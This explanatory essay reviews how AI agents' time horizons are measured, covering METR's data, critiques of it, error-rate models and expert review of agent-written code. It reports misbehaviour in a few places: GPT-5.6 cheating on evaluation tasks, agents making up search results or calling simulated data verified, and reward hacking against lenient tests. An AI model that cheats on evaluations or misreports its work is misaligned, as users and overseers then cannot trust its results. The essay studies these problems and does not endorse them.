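The lowest figure in the range is about the same as Opus 4.6's, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* (2026).

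Counting the cheating runs as failures assumes that the model could not have solved the tasks honestly, which may be too harsh, while counting them as successes assumes that it could have. Leaving them out avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most useful for locating the 50% point. The resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

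METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far ahead of others in software and research based on the long-term trend and other benchmark results from OpenAI, rather than the time-horizon figures. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR states that the review did not change its conclusions.

METR thinks the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the same model might get a different horizon under different prompts. If newer models cheat more often than older ones, the standard rule lowers their horizons for a reason other than lack of skill. The lower figure is fair for someone deciding whether to hand over a job, because an answer obtained by cheating is no use to them, but it may seriously underestimate how capable the model could be.

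### Tidy tasks and newcomers' hours

Nguyen and Fithian tested how well human time predicts difficulty, but they assumed, among other things, that the tasks represent real work and that human time means the same thing from one task to the next. In *Against the METR graph* (2026), Nathan Witkin disputes both assumptions and concludes that the chart cannot be fixed.

Witkin's objection to the tasks starts from the ways METR itself says they differ from real work. A program scores every task, the agent doesn't have to deal with other people or agents, resources are rarely tight, a single mistake rarely ruins the attempt, and the environment changes only when the agent changes it. Witkin points out that no model in the original paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and argues that this should have been the headline result.

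METR agrees that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work and that agents do worse on messy ones, but argues that performance improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves. Witkin's figure is also weaker evidence now because it describes models from early 2025 and before, and the newest models pass most of the tasks, including messier ones.

Witkin also suspected that models had seen some of the answers in training. Of the 35 HCAST task families he could trace, 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public tasks. METR later compared public and private tasks and found that the public ones made little difference for most models, which largely resolves this concern.

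Witkin's criticism of the human times is harder to dismiss. Each task had only about three successful timings, and METR recruited people mainly through its employees' professional networks. They earned $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, but only the fastest person on a task got the bonus for speed, so Witkin argues that the average contractor earned more by working slowly. METR's researchers watched recordings of 50 attempts and saw that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This may help explain why difficulty hardly rises with human time in that range, because reading instructions takes time without making the task harder for an agent.

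Witkin's strongest evidence is METR's finding that maintainers were 5 to 18 times as fast as contractors on changes to code the maintainers knew. METR itself describes its task lengths as the time a newcomer would need, so the disagreement is mostly about labeling. Witkin considers it misleading to present these as times for "humans", and a reader who has seen only the chart could easily mistake them for the time an engineer who knows the job would need.

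Witkin also rejects the usual defense that errors in the human times leave the trend intact. He argues that experts with the right background might save far more time on long tasks than on short ones. METR replied in a January note that its tasks cover a range of about 10,000 to 1, so even an error that grows with task length would have a limited effect on the doubling time. The arithmetic supports METR on the long-run trend. A range of 10,000 is about 13 doublings, and a fivefold error at the long end would remove 2.3 of them, making the doubling time about a fifth longer. But the rise from o3's 2 hours to Opus 4.6's 12 is only 2.6 doublings, and an error of the same size across that rise would remove nearly all of it. The recent speed-up is therefore much more exposed to Witkin's criticism than the trend since 2019.

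Witkin also complained that METR calculated its confidence intervals as if the human times were exact, and predicted that intervals accounting for their uncertainty would be enormous. ErnestScribbler later did much of this calculation, and the horizons' intervals widened by 14%. That increase covers random error from having few timings, but not the possibility that the whole group was unrepresentative, which the factor of 2.3 addresses.

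### Horizons in other kinds of work

A horizon also depends on the kind of work. In a July 2025 follow-up study, METR found that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those in software, partly because of the models' poor vision. At that ratio, a model with a 12-hour software horizon would manage screen tasks of 7 to 18 minutes, though the gap may have changed since the study. In its January note, METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, roughly a sixtieth of its software horizon.

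In some domains, the time a task takes a human is a poor guide to whether a model can do it. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that human time had little relation to success on questions about videos, and a 2026 finding by Mertens and colleagues of a weak relation across a broad range of work. Even within software, OpenAI found that the prices of jobs in a freelance benchmark, which ought to reflect the hours they take, did not correlate with the model's success rate. METR's note says its author doesn't know why.

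METR responds that time horizons differ greatly between domains but also grow exponentially in domains outside its own tasks. In a comment published by Transformer, Witkin argues that this isn't independent support, because many of the human times in the benchmarks for those domains are guesses and AI companies tune their models for all of the benchmarks. The same errors could therefore produce the same trend everywhere. The shared trend is some evidence that progress isn't peculiar to METR's tasks, but it is weaker evidence about work that no benchmark covers.

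Long research projects are an extreme case, because METR's collection has nothing like them. Its tasks are self-contained, while most work that takes people months involves colleagues. According to METR's note, a three-year horizon could mean that an agent can replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job alone. There is no right choice between these readings, because METR has no tasks in which an agent talks with a person over many turns.

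### Hours and capability

Even if METR had every human time exactly right, a model with a 12-hour horizon would not necessarily be more than twice as capable as one with a 5-hour horizon, because capability may not rise in proportion to hours. Similarly, a student who gets 6 out of 10 in a mathematics test is not 50% better at mathematics than one who gets 4.

Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 have roughly those two horizons. If the horizons are read literally, as proportional to capability, the improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was greater than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5, which hardly anyone believes. On a logarithmic scale, the change is a little over one doubling, the same as going from one minute to two and a half.

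The exponential growth in time horizons could come partly from how much longer people take on harder tasks. If each equal step in difficulty doubles the time a person needs, an AI system whose ability rises at a steady rate would have a horizon that doubles at regular intervals. Nguyen and Fithian found a close match between ability and METR's chart, which fits this explanation because the chart has a logarithmic axis. The match can't prove the explanation, since their measure of ability also depends on the formula they chose.

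METR argues that an exponential curve describes the growth in time horizons well. For models released up to March 2025, it fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and METR has seen no sign of growth slowing. This supports the claim that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles at a fairly steady rate, but not that AI is becoming exponentially more capable or useful. METR warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work a company can automate. An agent that needs human help half as often may fail in more complicated ways, so each failure takes a person longer to fix.

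### Claims about level, ranking and trend

Rankings are somewhat firmer than the individual figures, because agents tend to pass and fail the same tasks, so an unusual task affects all their scores. When METR remeasured 14 models for Time Horizon 1.1, the new estimates generally fell within the old intervals, and the six models in the earlier table kept their order. Large gaps, such as the one between GPT-4 and o3, are therefore reliable, but METR sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. Even the broad ranking is uncertain for GPT-5.6 Sol, since one way of counting puts it level with Opus 4.6 and another puts it far above.

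METR's error bars on a model's time horizon have usually been a factor of about two in each direction, and they are wider for the newest models. The METR researcher who wrote the January note had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The best models' progress from tasks of a few seconds in 2019 to tasks of many hours in 2026 is well established, provided that task length means the time a capable newcomer would need and the tasks are self-contained software work. The exact figures at the top of the range are not well established. The title of the November update from Kinniment and colleagues describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

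The long-run growth rate is the best-supported figure, because it barely changes with the choice of curve or with random errors in the human times. Fast growth also limits how far errors in the horizons themselves would shift the dates. If every horizon were ten times too long, models would reach any given length 3.3 doublings later than the chart implies, which is about two years at the original seven-month doubling time and one year at the 3.6-month doubling time reported in November.

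The future course of the trend is much less certain. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss fitted four reasonable growth models to METR's data. All four fitted about equally well and gave similar results for the past, but their forecasts differed greatly. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect growth to speed up as horizons lengthen. According to METR's January note, changing the single number that controls this speed-up in the project's model can move the forecast arrival of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

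## How errors build up over a long chain of steps

An agent with a 50% chance of finishing a 16-hour task would have only a 25% chance of finishing a task made up of two such halves, because it would have to succeed in both. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, used this arithmetic in a simple theory of why agents fail at long tasks. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he proposed that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal error in every minute of a task, where the minutes are those a human would need to do the work.

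### A constant rate of fatal errors

Let λ be the agent's chance of a fatal error in one minute of human time. It gets through one minute with probability 1 − λ, and through t minutes with probability (1 − λ)^t. At the 50% horizon h, (1 − λ)^h = 1/2, so 1 − λ = 2^(−1/h). The chance of finishing a task of length t is then

p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

If an agent's 50% horizon is h hours of human time, each additional h hours of task length halves its chance of success, like the half-life of a radioactive substance. The longest task it can do at success rate p takes a human h · log₂(1/p) hours. With a 50% horizon of 16 hours, an agent can do tasks of about 5.2 hours at 80% success, 2.4 hours at 90% and only 14 minutes at 99%. It makes a fatal error in about 4% of the hours of human work it attempts, which is too often for most work that needs near-perfect reliability.

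The theory treats a task as a chain of subtasks in which failing any one fails the whole task. The total time the task would take a human determines the chance of success, so it makes no difference whether an hour's work is divided into six ten-minute pieces or sixty one-minute pieces. If the theory is right, agents seldom recover from their mistakes, since a repaired error wouldn't fail the task.

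The theory also explains why horizons at different success rates grow at the same pace. If the error rate halves every seven months, the horizons at all success rates double in that time. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons doubled every 204 days, at almost the same rate as 50% horizons.

### Predicted and measured 80% horizons

Ord fitted exponential curves to Kwa and colleagues' results for six agents and judged that they matched the data about as well as METR's logistic curves, although an exponential curve has one adjustable number instead of two. The prediction for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that data, was close, but later models did worse at the 80% success level than the exponential curves predict.

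| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon at a constant error rate | METR's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 33 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 3 hours 51 minutes | About 1 hour 10 minutes |

The Opus 4.5 figures are the first estimates, reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The Opus 4.6 figures come from METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

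All four 80% horizons are shorter than predicted, although chance could explain any one of the misses. For example, METR's 95% interval for GPT-5's 80% horizon ran from 8 to 65 minutes, which includes the predicted 44. The curve-fitting mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 explains some of the gap in the first three rows, because it generally made 80% horizons too short. Opus 4.6's figures include the correction, but its 80% horizon is still less than a third of the prediction.

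Much of the gap between Opus 4.6's measured 80% horizon and the one a constant error rate predicts comes from failures on very easy tasks. At a constant error rate, the model should fail a one-minute task about once in a thousand attempts, but it fails such tasks more often. When METR excluded failures on tasks under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon was nine hours and the 80% horizon was just over two hours. A constant rate would predict an 80% horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes in that test, so most of the gap disappears.

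### Easy and hard tasks of the same length

The theory also fails to predict how an agent's repeated attempts at a task turn out. GPT-5, for example, succeeded in all six attempts on about a third of the tasks near its horizon and failed in all six on another third. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task of that length, each of these outcomes would occur on only one task in 64 on average.

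Tasks that take people the same time must therefore differ greatly in how hard they are for GPT-5. This variation alone could produce the short 80% horizon, even if the error rate is constant within each task. For example, if the agent succeeds on 137-minute tasks 90% of the time for the easier half and 10% for the harder half, it averages 50%. Its half-life would then be about 15 hours on the easier tasks and 41 minutes on the harder ones. On 28-minute tasks, its success rates would be 98% and 62%, which average 80%.

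This invented mixture gives an 80% horizon of 28 minutes, close to the 25 that METR measured, even though every individual task follows Ord's rule. It also raises the average success rate on very long tasks, from 25% to 41% at twice the 50% horizon, because the agent still completes most of the easier tasks.

A manager who could tell easier tasks from harder ones could delegate easier tasks of up to 4 hours 50 minutes, but harder ones of only up to 13 minutes, at an 80% success rate. Without knowing which kind a task is, the manager would have to use the 28-minute limit for both.

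Statisticians disagree about how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, so even 80% horizons are uncertain. Moss calculated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty for their length, but only 0.8 minutes for tasks picked at random. METR's figure was 15 minutes. In a comment on the analysis, a statistician who works with METR said his own model gave 80% horizons about twice METR's for recent AI models. He suspected that Moss had counted errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans as real differences in difficulty.

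### Whether the error rate changes during a task

In January 2026 the researcher Gus Hamilton dropped the assumption that the error rate is constant. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a *Weibull curve*, a standard tool for studying how long things last before they fail. It can be written as

p(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If k = 1, this is Ord's formula. The error rate falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, and mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones. The table shows what a k of 0.6 would mean for an agent with a 16-hour horizon.

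| Success rate | Task length at a constant error rate | Task length if k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 32 hours | 51 hours |
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 42 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |

In February 2026, Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and dropped the assumption of a constant error rate (the "hazard rate" in statistics). People had an even lower k, about 0.37. Ord had already noticed in 2025 that METR's human contractors succeeded about half the time on 90-minute tasks and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks, where a constant rate would predict about 6%. People may be better than agents at correcting earlier mistakes, but METR's contractors also differ in ability, and mixing strong and weak people produces the same pattern.

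The same problem affects the results for agents. In the mixture of easier and harder tasks above, the error rate never changes within a task. But the agent soon fails on most of the harder tasks, so the remaining runs are mostly on easier ones, and the average error rate falls. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that if a logistic curve's 80% horizon is less than a quarter of its 50% horizon, the error rate within each task could be constant, falling or rising. The curves for GPT-5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 all meet this condition, so Hamilton's fits can't show that agents become less error-prone as they work.

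Zhao used repeated runs to get around the problem. If the error rate is constant within each task, two runs of a two-hour task expose the agent to as many hours of possible errors as one run of a four-hour task, so both short runs should succeed about as often as the one long run. If the rate rises during a task, the four-hour run is riskier, so the task length at which one run succeeds as often as both two-hour runs should be less than four hours. In METR's current collection, that length was typically about 2 hours 50 minutes for the best models, which points to a rising error rate.

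The evidence for a rise is suggestive but inconclusive. All five of the best models showed a statistically clear rise on METR's original tasks, even when Zhao compared only runs that METR had started at different times. Three of five models showed one on the newer collection. But none of the ten best models showed a clear rise when Zhao used only newer tasks with measured human times. No model showed a clear fall in any of the main analyses.

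The calculation also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Even a real rise could mean that difficulty for agents grows faster than the time humans need, without any build-up of errors. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to test agents on the same task cut off at several points.

### Five questions in a row

Errors also build up over a series of follow-up questions. In the email-sorting example, suppose the agent has to answer five: whether the fall in accuracy is real, which data caused it, whether the repair worked, whether the new test emails are harder, and what makes them harder. If each answer has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

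If the agent checks each answer and corrects half its errors, each answer is right 95% of the time, and all five are right 77% of the time.

| Chance that each answer is right | 5 answers all right | 10 answers all right | 20 answers all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

Checking becomes more valuable as the chain gets longer. Over 20 questions, catching half the errors triples the chance that every answer is right. But a check only helps if it can find the error. Rerunning the same agent is a poor check on the one-third of tasks that GPT-5 always fails, because the second run will fail too. If both runs give the same wrong answer, their agreement may make it look more trustworthy.

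Multiplying the chances assumes that errors are independent, meaning that one wrong answer makes another neither more nor less likely. In practice, an agent that misunderstands the email system may get all five answers wrong for the same reason. The chance of five right answers would be 90% if errors always came together like this and 50% if no two ever occurred in the same chain, compared with 59% if errors were independent.

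The simple calculation also fails when the agent can recover from its mistakes. If the agent blames the wrong batch of data, it may discover the mistake when retraining doesn't improve the score. The final report could then be right even though an earlier answer was wrong.

An early wrong finding can also misdirect everything after it. If the agent wrongly concludes that the new emails are harder, it may spend the night producing a detailed explanation of something that isn't true. If one wrong answer makes all later ones useless, an agent with a 90% chance of being right at each of five steps gets an average of 3.7 useful answers, compared with 4.5 if each answer is useful on its own.

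### Where errors enter and why they last

A model's mistakes can make further mistakes more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, inserted wrong answers into the record of a model's earlier turns and measured its accuracy at turn 100. The more wrong answers they inserted, the less accurate the model was. A long record also reduced accuracy by itself. Larger models were less affected by the length of the record, but they were no better at handling the errors in it.

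When the Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, earlier errors in the record no longer affected their answers, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Modern agents usually reason before they act, so this kind of build-up may be a smaller problem for them. But the experiment tested whether a model could answer the next question correctly despite earlier errors. In an investigation, the agent also has to notice that a past conclusion was wrong and stop relying on it.

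In November 2026 Wang and colleagues looked for where the error began in 95 failed runs by six systems, each made up of several agents working together. Most of the runs were attempts to answer research-style questions using the web and other tools. For each run, a separate copy of Claude read the full record and identified the earliest mistake that led to the failure.

The mistakes occurred at a median of 18% of the way through the run but typically became visible much later. In 42% of the runs the first mistake was a bad decision made with adequate information, and in 26% an agent made something up, such as the result of a search it had never run. *Failure as a Process* (2026), which Wang and colleagues cite, found a similar delay between first errors and their symptoms in 1,794 runs by coding agents.

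A run often continues long after the fatal mistake, and the extra steps make the mistake look earlier as a share of the whole run. The 18% figure therefore doesn't show that agents are most error-prone at the start. An agent that goes wrong at step 10 and then repeats itself until step 100 made its mistake 10% of the way through, but the figure would be 50% if it had stopped at step 20.

In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs, an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. One agent that was supposed to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

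An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agents made a new plan that still relied on the false belief, and the problem returned in another form. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state just before the mistake would have been enough to fix the error in 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would probably have repeated the mistake.

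These figures don't measure how often agents recover, because a run in which an agent repaired its mistake would probably have succeeded, and the sample leaves out successful runs. Many of the runs were also short, with a median of 9 steps in the larger of the two main groups and 33 in the other. No person checked a sample of Claude's classifications, but the researchers compared them with existing human labels for 88 runs. In 59% of those runs, Claude placed the start of the error within one step of the human label. Some disagreement was to be expected, because the human labels marked the step whose correction would have prevented the failure, which can come after the first mistake.

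Wang and colleagues estimated that an independent judge who read the neglected evidence could have caught the error in 74% of the runs. Nobody has rerun the agents with such a judge to test this estimate.

### Why nobody can measure a 99% horizon

To tell a 99% success rate from a 97% one, researchers have to observe rare failures. An agent that fails one task in a hundred will fail about three in a test of 300. If an agent passes all 300, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. In its January note on limitations, METR estimated that it would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, but its whole collection had 228. Running fewer tasks many times wouldn't help, because an agent's results on the same task are so similar.

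The tasks used to measure a 99% horizon would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% were broken, even a perfect agent would succeed on only 98%, and METR would estimate its 99% horizon as zero. The tasks would need to be very short too, perhaps 14 minutes or even 50 seconds for an agent with a 16-hour horizon. METR says that such short tasks are harder to design and to time reliably.

Curves that fit the existing results equally well imply very different time horizons at a 99% success rate, so researchers can't just extend one of them. Hamilton compared the Weibull curve with METR's logistic curve on 14 models, and each fitted seven better. The two curves nearly agree for success rates between 20% and 80%, but Ord noted that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull as under the logistic. Hamilton estimated that telling the curves apart at failure rates of around one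 in 10,000 would take more than 10,000 tasks.

Forecasts of when agents will be reliable enough for demanding work depend heavily on the choice of curve. At a constant error rate, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about six doublings after the 50% horizon does. With a k of 0.6, the gap is about ten doublings. If horizons at every success rate keep doubling every 3.6 months, six doublings take just under two years and ten take about three.

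## The same work judged by automatic tests and by experts

METR's time horizons depend on automatic scoring. But code can pass every automatic test and still be unacceptable to the people who need it, because it breaks a feature the tests don't cover or is too tangled to maintain. METR measured how often this happens by asking people to review agent-written code that had already been tested automatically.

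### A first comparison in 2025

In a randomized trial in early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI tools. This was surprising because many of their tasks took about an hour, which was also roughly Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% time horizon. That August, METR's *Research Update* (2025) explored one possible explanation, that automatic scoring made models look more useful than they were.

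METR took 18 tasks from the trial, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib-js and three from the Python tool Hypothesis. The projects' maintainers, who look after the code and decide what goes into it, had spent between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, averaging 1.3 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks in a basic scaffold. METR then ran the model's code against tests that the original human developers had written and the model had not seen.

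One task was to write a function that extracts part of a text without splitting an emoji, which a computer may store as several symbols. In one of the task's 26 tests, the function is given emojis of a flower, a pizza and a pointing hand, and must return the second one, the pizza. A program can check that instantly, but none of the tests checks whether the agent explained the function to future users or followed the project's style.

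The agent's code passed all the tests in 38% of runs, with a 95% interval of 19 to 57%, which is consistent with a one-hour horizon. METR's researchers then read 15 of the changes, each for a different task. They judged that none was ready to merge into the project's main code, although four had passed the tests.

| Problem | Changes that passed the tests (4) | Changes that failed the tests (11) |
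|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests of its own | 100% | 91% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other poor code quality | 50% | 64% |

Apart from the main function, the changes that passed had about as many problems as the ones that failed. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair each of the four, about a third of the time a maintainer had needed for an average task. The agent had done a useful part of the job, but much less than its test results suggested.

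Four changes are too few to estimate a rejection rate. If reviewers accepted half of all such changes, they would reject all four about one time in 16. The reviewers were METR's own researchers, and both projects have stricter standards than much other software.

### Maintainers review 296 code changes

In March 2026, METR (2026) reported a larger study, in which real maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents. The changes addressed 95 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark drawn from open-source software. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI regularly cite results from it, according to The Decoder. Two of the reviewers maintained scikit-learn, one Sphinx and one pytest. The changes came from five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of the 296 changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had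 failed.

The maintainers decided whether to merge each change or send it back, without knowing whether a person or an agent had written it. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, the one fault that all four passing changes had shared in 2025. The problems were also much smaller this time, with the human solutions changing about 17 lines of code on average.

METR included 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68%. Many of the rejections were probably close calls, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human changes as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. METR therefore divides the models' acceptance rates by 68%, so a model that matches the human rate scores 100%. The averages below are approximate and based on METR's results.

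| Outcome, averaged over the five models | Share of the 95 problems |
|---|---|
| Change passed the automatic tests | 56% |
| Maintainers would merge the change | 21% |
| Maintainers would merge the change, after dividing by 68% | 31% |

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. The adjustment is uncertain because it relies on only 47 human changes. The maintainers' true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the last figure in the table between 26% and 38%, still far below 56%.

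The comparison with people is unequal because each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while the human changes were finished versions, and developers usually revise their work after reviewers' comments. METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of passing review, and thinks better prompting could probably solve many of the problems.

Some of the rejected changes were wordy or ignored the project's standards. Others broke unrelated code or failed to solve the problem, even though they passed the tests. The mix of faults differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more changes accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more that passed the tests without solving the problem. Opus 4's acceptance rate was hardly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of its failures were only about code quality. Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality.

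METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than Anthropic's models on code quality, a difference that test results alone would not have shown. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 problems, Opus 4 on 60 and Sonnet 4.5 on 63.

Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI warns that developers write the tests in open-source projects to check one particular change, so a different but correct solution may fail them. This was rare in METR's study, where the 31 failed changes covered 27 problems and the tests had failed a valid solution on only one of them. The tests on these projects were therefore mostly too lenient. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so acceptance rates may differ for the models of late 2026.

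### Designing evaluations and scoring arguments

The maintainers were judging code that had to work, which a program can largely check. The November 2026 update from Kinniment and colleagues, which added METR's longer tasks, also includes two kinds of work that depend far more on judgment.

When an AI system designs a new evaluation of AI systems, a program can confirm that the evaluation runs, but people who build evaluations professionally have to judge whether it measures an ability worth knowing about or would be easy to cheat on. METR's staff did not consider any AI-designed evaluation useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report by MIT Technology Review.

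The same summary describes newer models more favorably. METR rated models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Newsroom America doesn't explain where the bar is, or how a model could be above it without producing anything useful. METR may have set the bar below usefulness, perhaps at a design that a researcher could rework, or the harsher finding may mostly describe older models.

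A score of zero is also hard to interpret without knowing how human designs would score, as the maintainer study showed for code. Suppose METR's staff would find only one in ten of their colleagues' first drafts useful. A model as good as those colleagues would still have about a 12% chance of producing 20 designs in a row that nobody found useful.

In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. It may resemble a task that METR (2026) used in September to test Opus 5.5 before its release, based on a dataset of conceptual arguments and their ratings. The same evaluation also included a version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Measuring training time is enough to determine the winner of that competition, but the quality of an argument can only be judged by careful readers.

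Scoring an argument is presumably also a short task. Errors have little time to build up, so the theories about long chains of steps can't explain why models do worse at it than people. The models may be worse at spotting flaws in reasoning. They may also disagree with the human raters about what makes an argument good, which is harder to call a mistake.

### Possible causes of the gap

Many researchers attribute the gap to how models are trained. METR argued in 2025 that models trained by reinforcement learning with automatic scores would probably do better on work that a program can score than on other work. The faults in the four passing changes fit this explanation, since most concerned things the tests didn't measure.

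The speed-up that Epoch AI found in programming and mathematics did not extend to WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. A program scores that benchmark too, so progress there should also have sped up if easy checking were enough. Epoch AI suggests an explanation: AI companies had not focused their recent training on problems in this format, in which the model has no outside tools. If so, tasks that are easy to check are easy to train on, but models improve faster at them only if companies do that training. However, Epoch AI could have missed a speed-up, because it had only about a year of earlier WeirdML results for comparison.

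GPT-5 and Anthropic's models had nearly equal test results but differed substantially in code quality. This also suggests that quality may depend on choices companies make in training. METR didn't investigate what caused the difference.

Slow feedback is another proposed cause. With a test suite that runs in a minute, a model can make more than a thousand scored attempts a day on one machine. Finding out whether a new research direction was worthwhile might take three months, which allows only four results a year, each affected by luck. Newsroom America gives choosing a research direction as an example of work where reinforcement learning is hard to apply because success is slow to confirm.

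The evidence for this cause is weaker. The cause follows from how reinforcement learning works, but neither of METR's code studies compared tasks with fast and slow feedback. Slow feedback also can't explain the whole gap, because a maintainer can judge a 17-line change fairly quickly. And people get slow feedback on research directions too, so the delay better explains why models improve slowly at choosing them than why experts choose better.

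Maintainers found code that had passed the tests without solving the problem, and one of the four passing changes in the 2025 comparison had the same fault. Part of the gap therefore exists because the automatic tests passed incorrect work. If companies train on such scores, they may teach models to produce work that only looks complete. METR warned in 2025 that improving models against incomplete tests could make reward hacking worse.

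All three causes can operate together, and they call for different remedies. Better tests would catch more of the broken code but would do little for someone choosing a research direction, because nobody will know the right answer for months.

### A growing chasm or a steady lag

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they still expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks, and welcomed the move toward more creative evaluations.

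In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that benchmarks favor clear-cut tasks over the messier work people do in their jobs, because a machine must be able to mark the answers right or wrong. He finds that forecasts based on such benchmarks increasingly diverge from records of AI use inside OpenAI and Google. This is weaker evidence of a gap between benchmark tasks and real work than it may seem, since forecasts that were simply too steep would also diverge from the records.

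The opposing view is that AI systems will improve at open-ended work as they have at verifiable work, only later. METR raised this possibility in 2025, after seeing Claude 3.7 Sonnet make decent but incomplete progress on documentation, tests and style. If language models can learn to judge such qualities well, companies can use those judgments as training scores, and the gap is less likely to be a fundamental barrier. The argument-scoring result is a reason for doubt, because a model that judges arguments worse than people do would produce poor scores for training, though judging whether documentation is complete may well be easier.

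The two views are easy to confuse, because a steady lag can also look like a growing gap. In the invented example below, agents can complete verifiable tasks that take people 8 hours and open-ended tasks that take people 1 hour. The length of the verifiable tasks doubles every four months. Open-ended tasks follow exactly a year behind if the lag is steady, but their length doubles only every eight months if there is a growing chasm.

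| | Verifiable tasks | Open-ended tasks, steady lag | Open-ended tasks, growing chasm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 8 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| In one year | 64 hours | 8 hours | 2.8 hours |
| In two years | 512 hours | 64 hours | 8 hours |

Under the steady lag, the difference in length between the two kinds of task grows from 7 hours to 448, but the verifiable tasks are always eight times as long and the delay is always a year. Under the growing chasm, the ratio of their lengths rises from 8 to 64, and the delay doubles to two years. The difference in hours grows in both cases, so its growth alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

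The maintainer study is the closest thing to a direct test, and its results are weak. The share of problems on which maintainers would merge the agent's change rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the share on which it passed the tests. The standard error was 5.5 points, so chance could explain the difference. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn, the maintainers' figure rose faster than the test figure. Also, once models pass nearly all the tests, any further rise in the maintainers' figure must narrow the gap, because the test figure cannot exceed 100%.

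The move from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year supports the view that the lag is steady, as does the improvement in code quality from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5. Neither shows how long the lag is or whether it is growing. But OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. This shows a gap at only one point in time, which would exist under either view.

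All-or-nothing judgments make the trend harder to see, because a maintainer will merge a change only if it meets every standard. If there are five independent standards, an agent that goes from meeting each one 80% of the time to 95% would raise its share of accepted changes from 33% to 77%. An agent could therefore improve for a long time with few of its changes accepted and then seem to catch up suddenly. METR's 2025 reviewers found at least three kinds of fault in each of the 15 changes, so an agent could have eliminated two kinds of fault from all 15 and still had none accepted.

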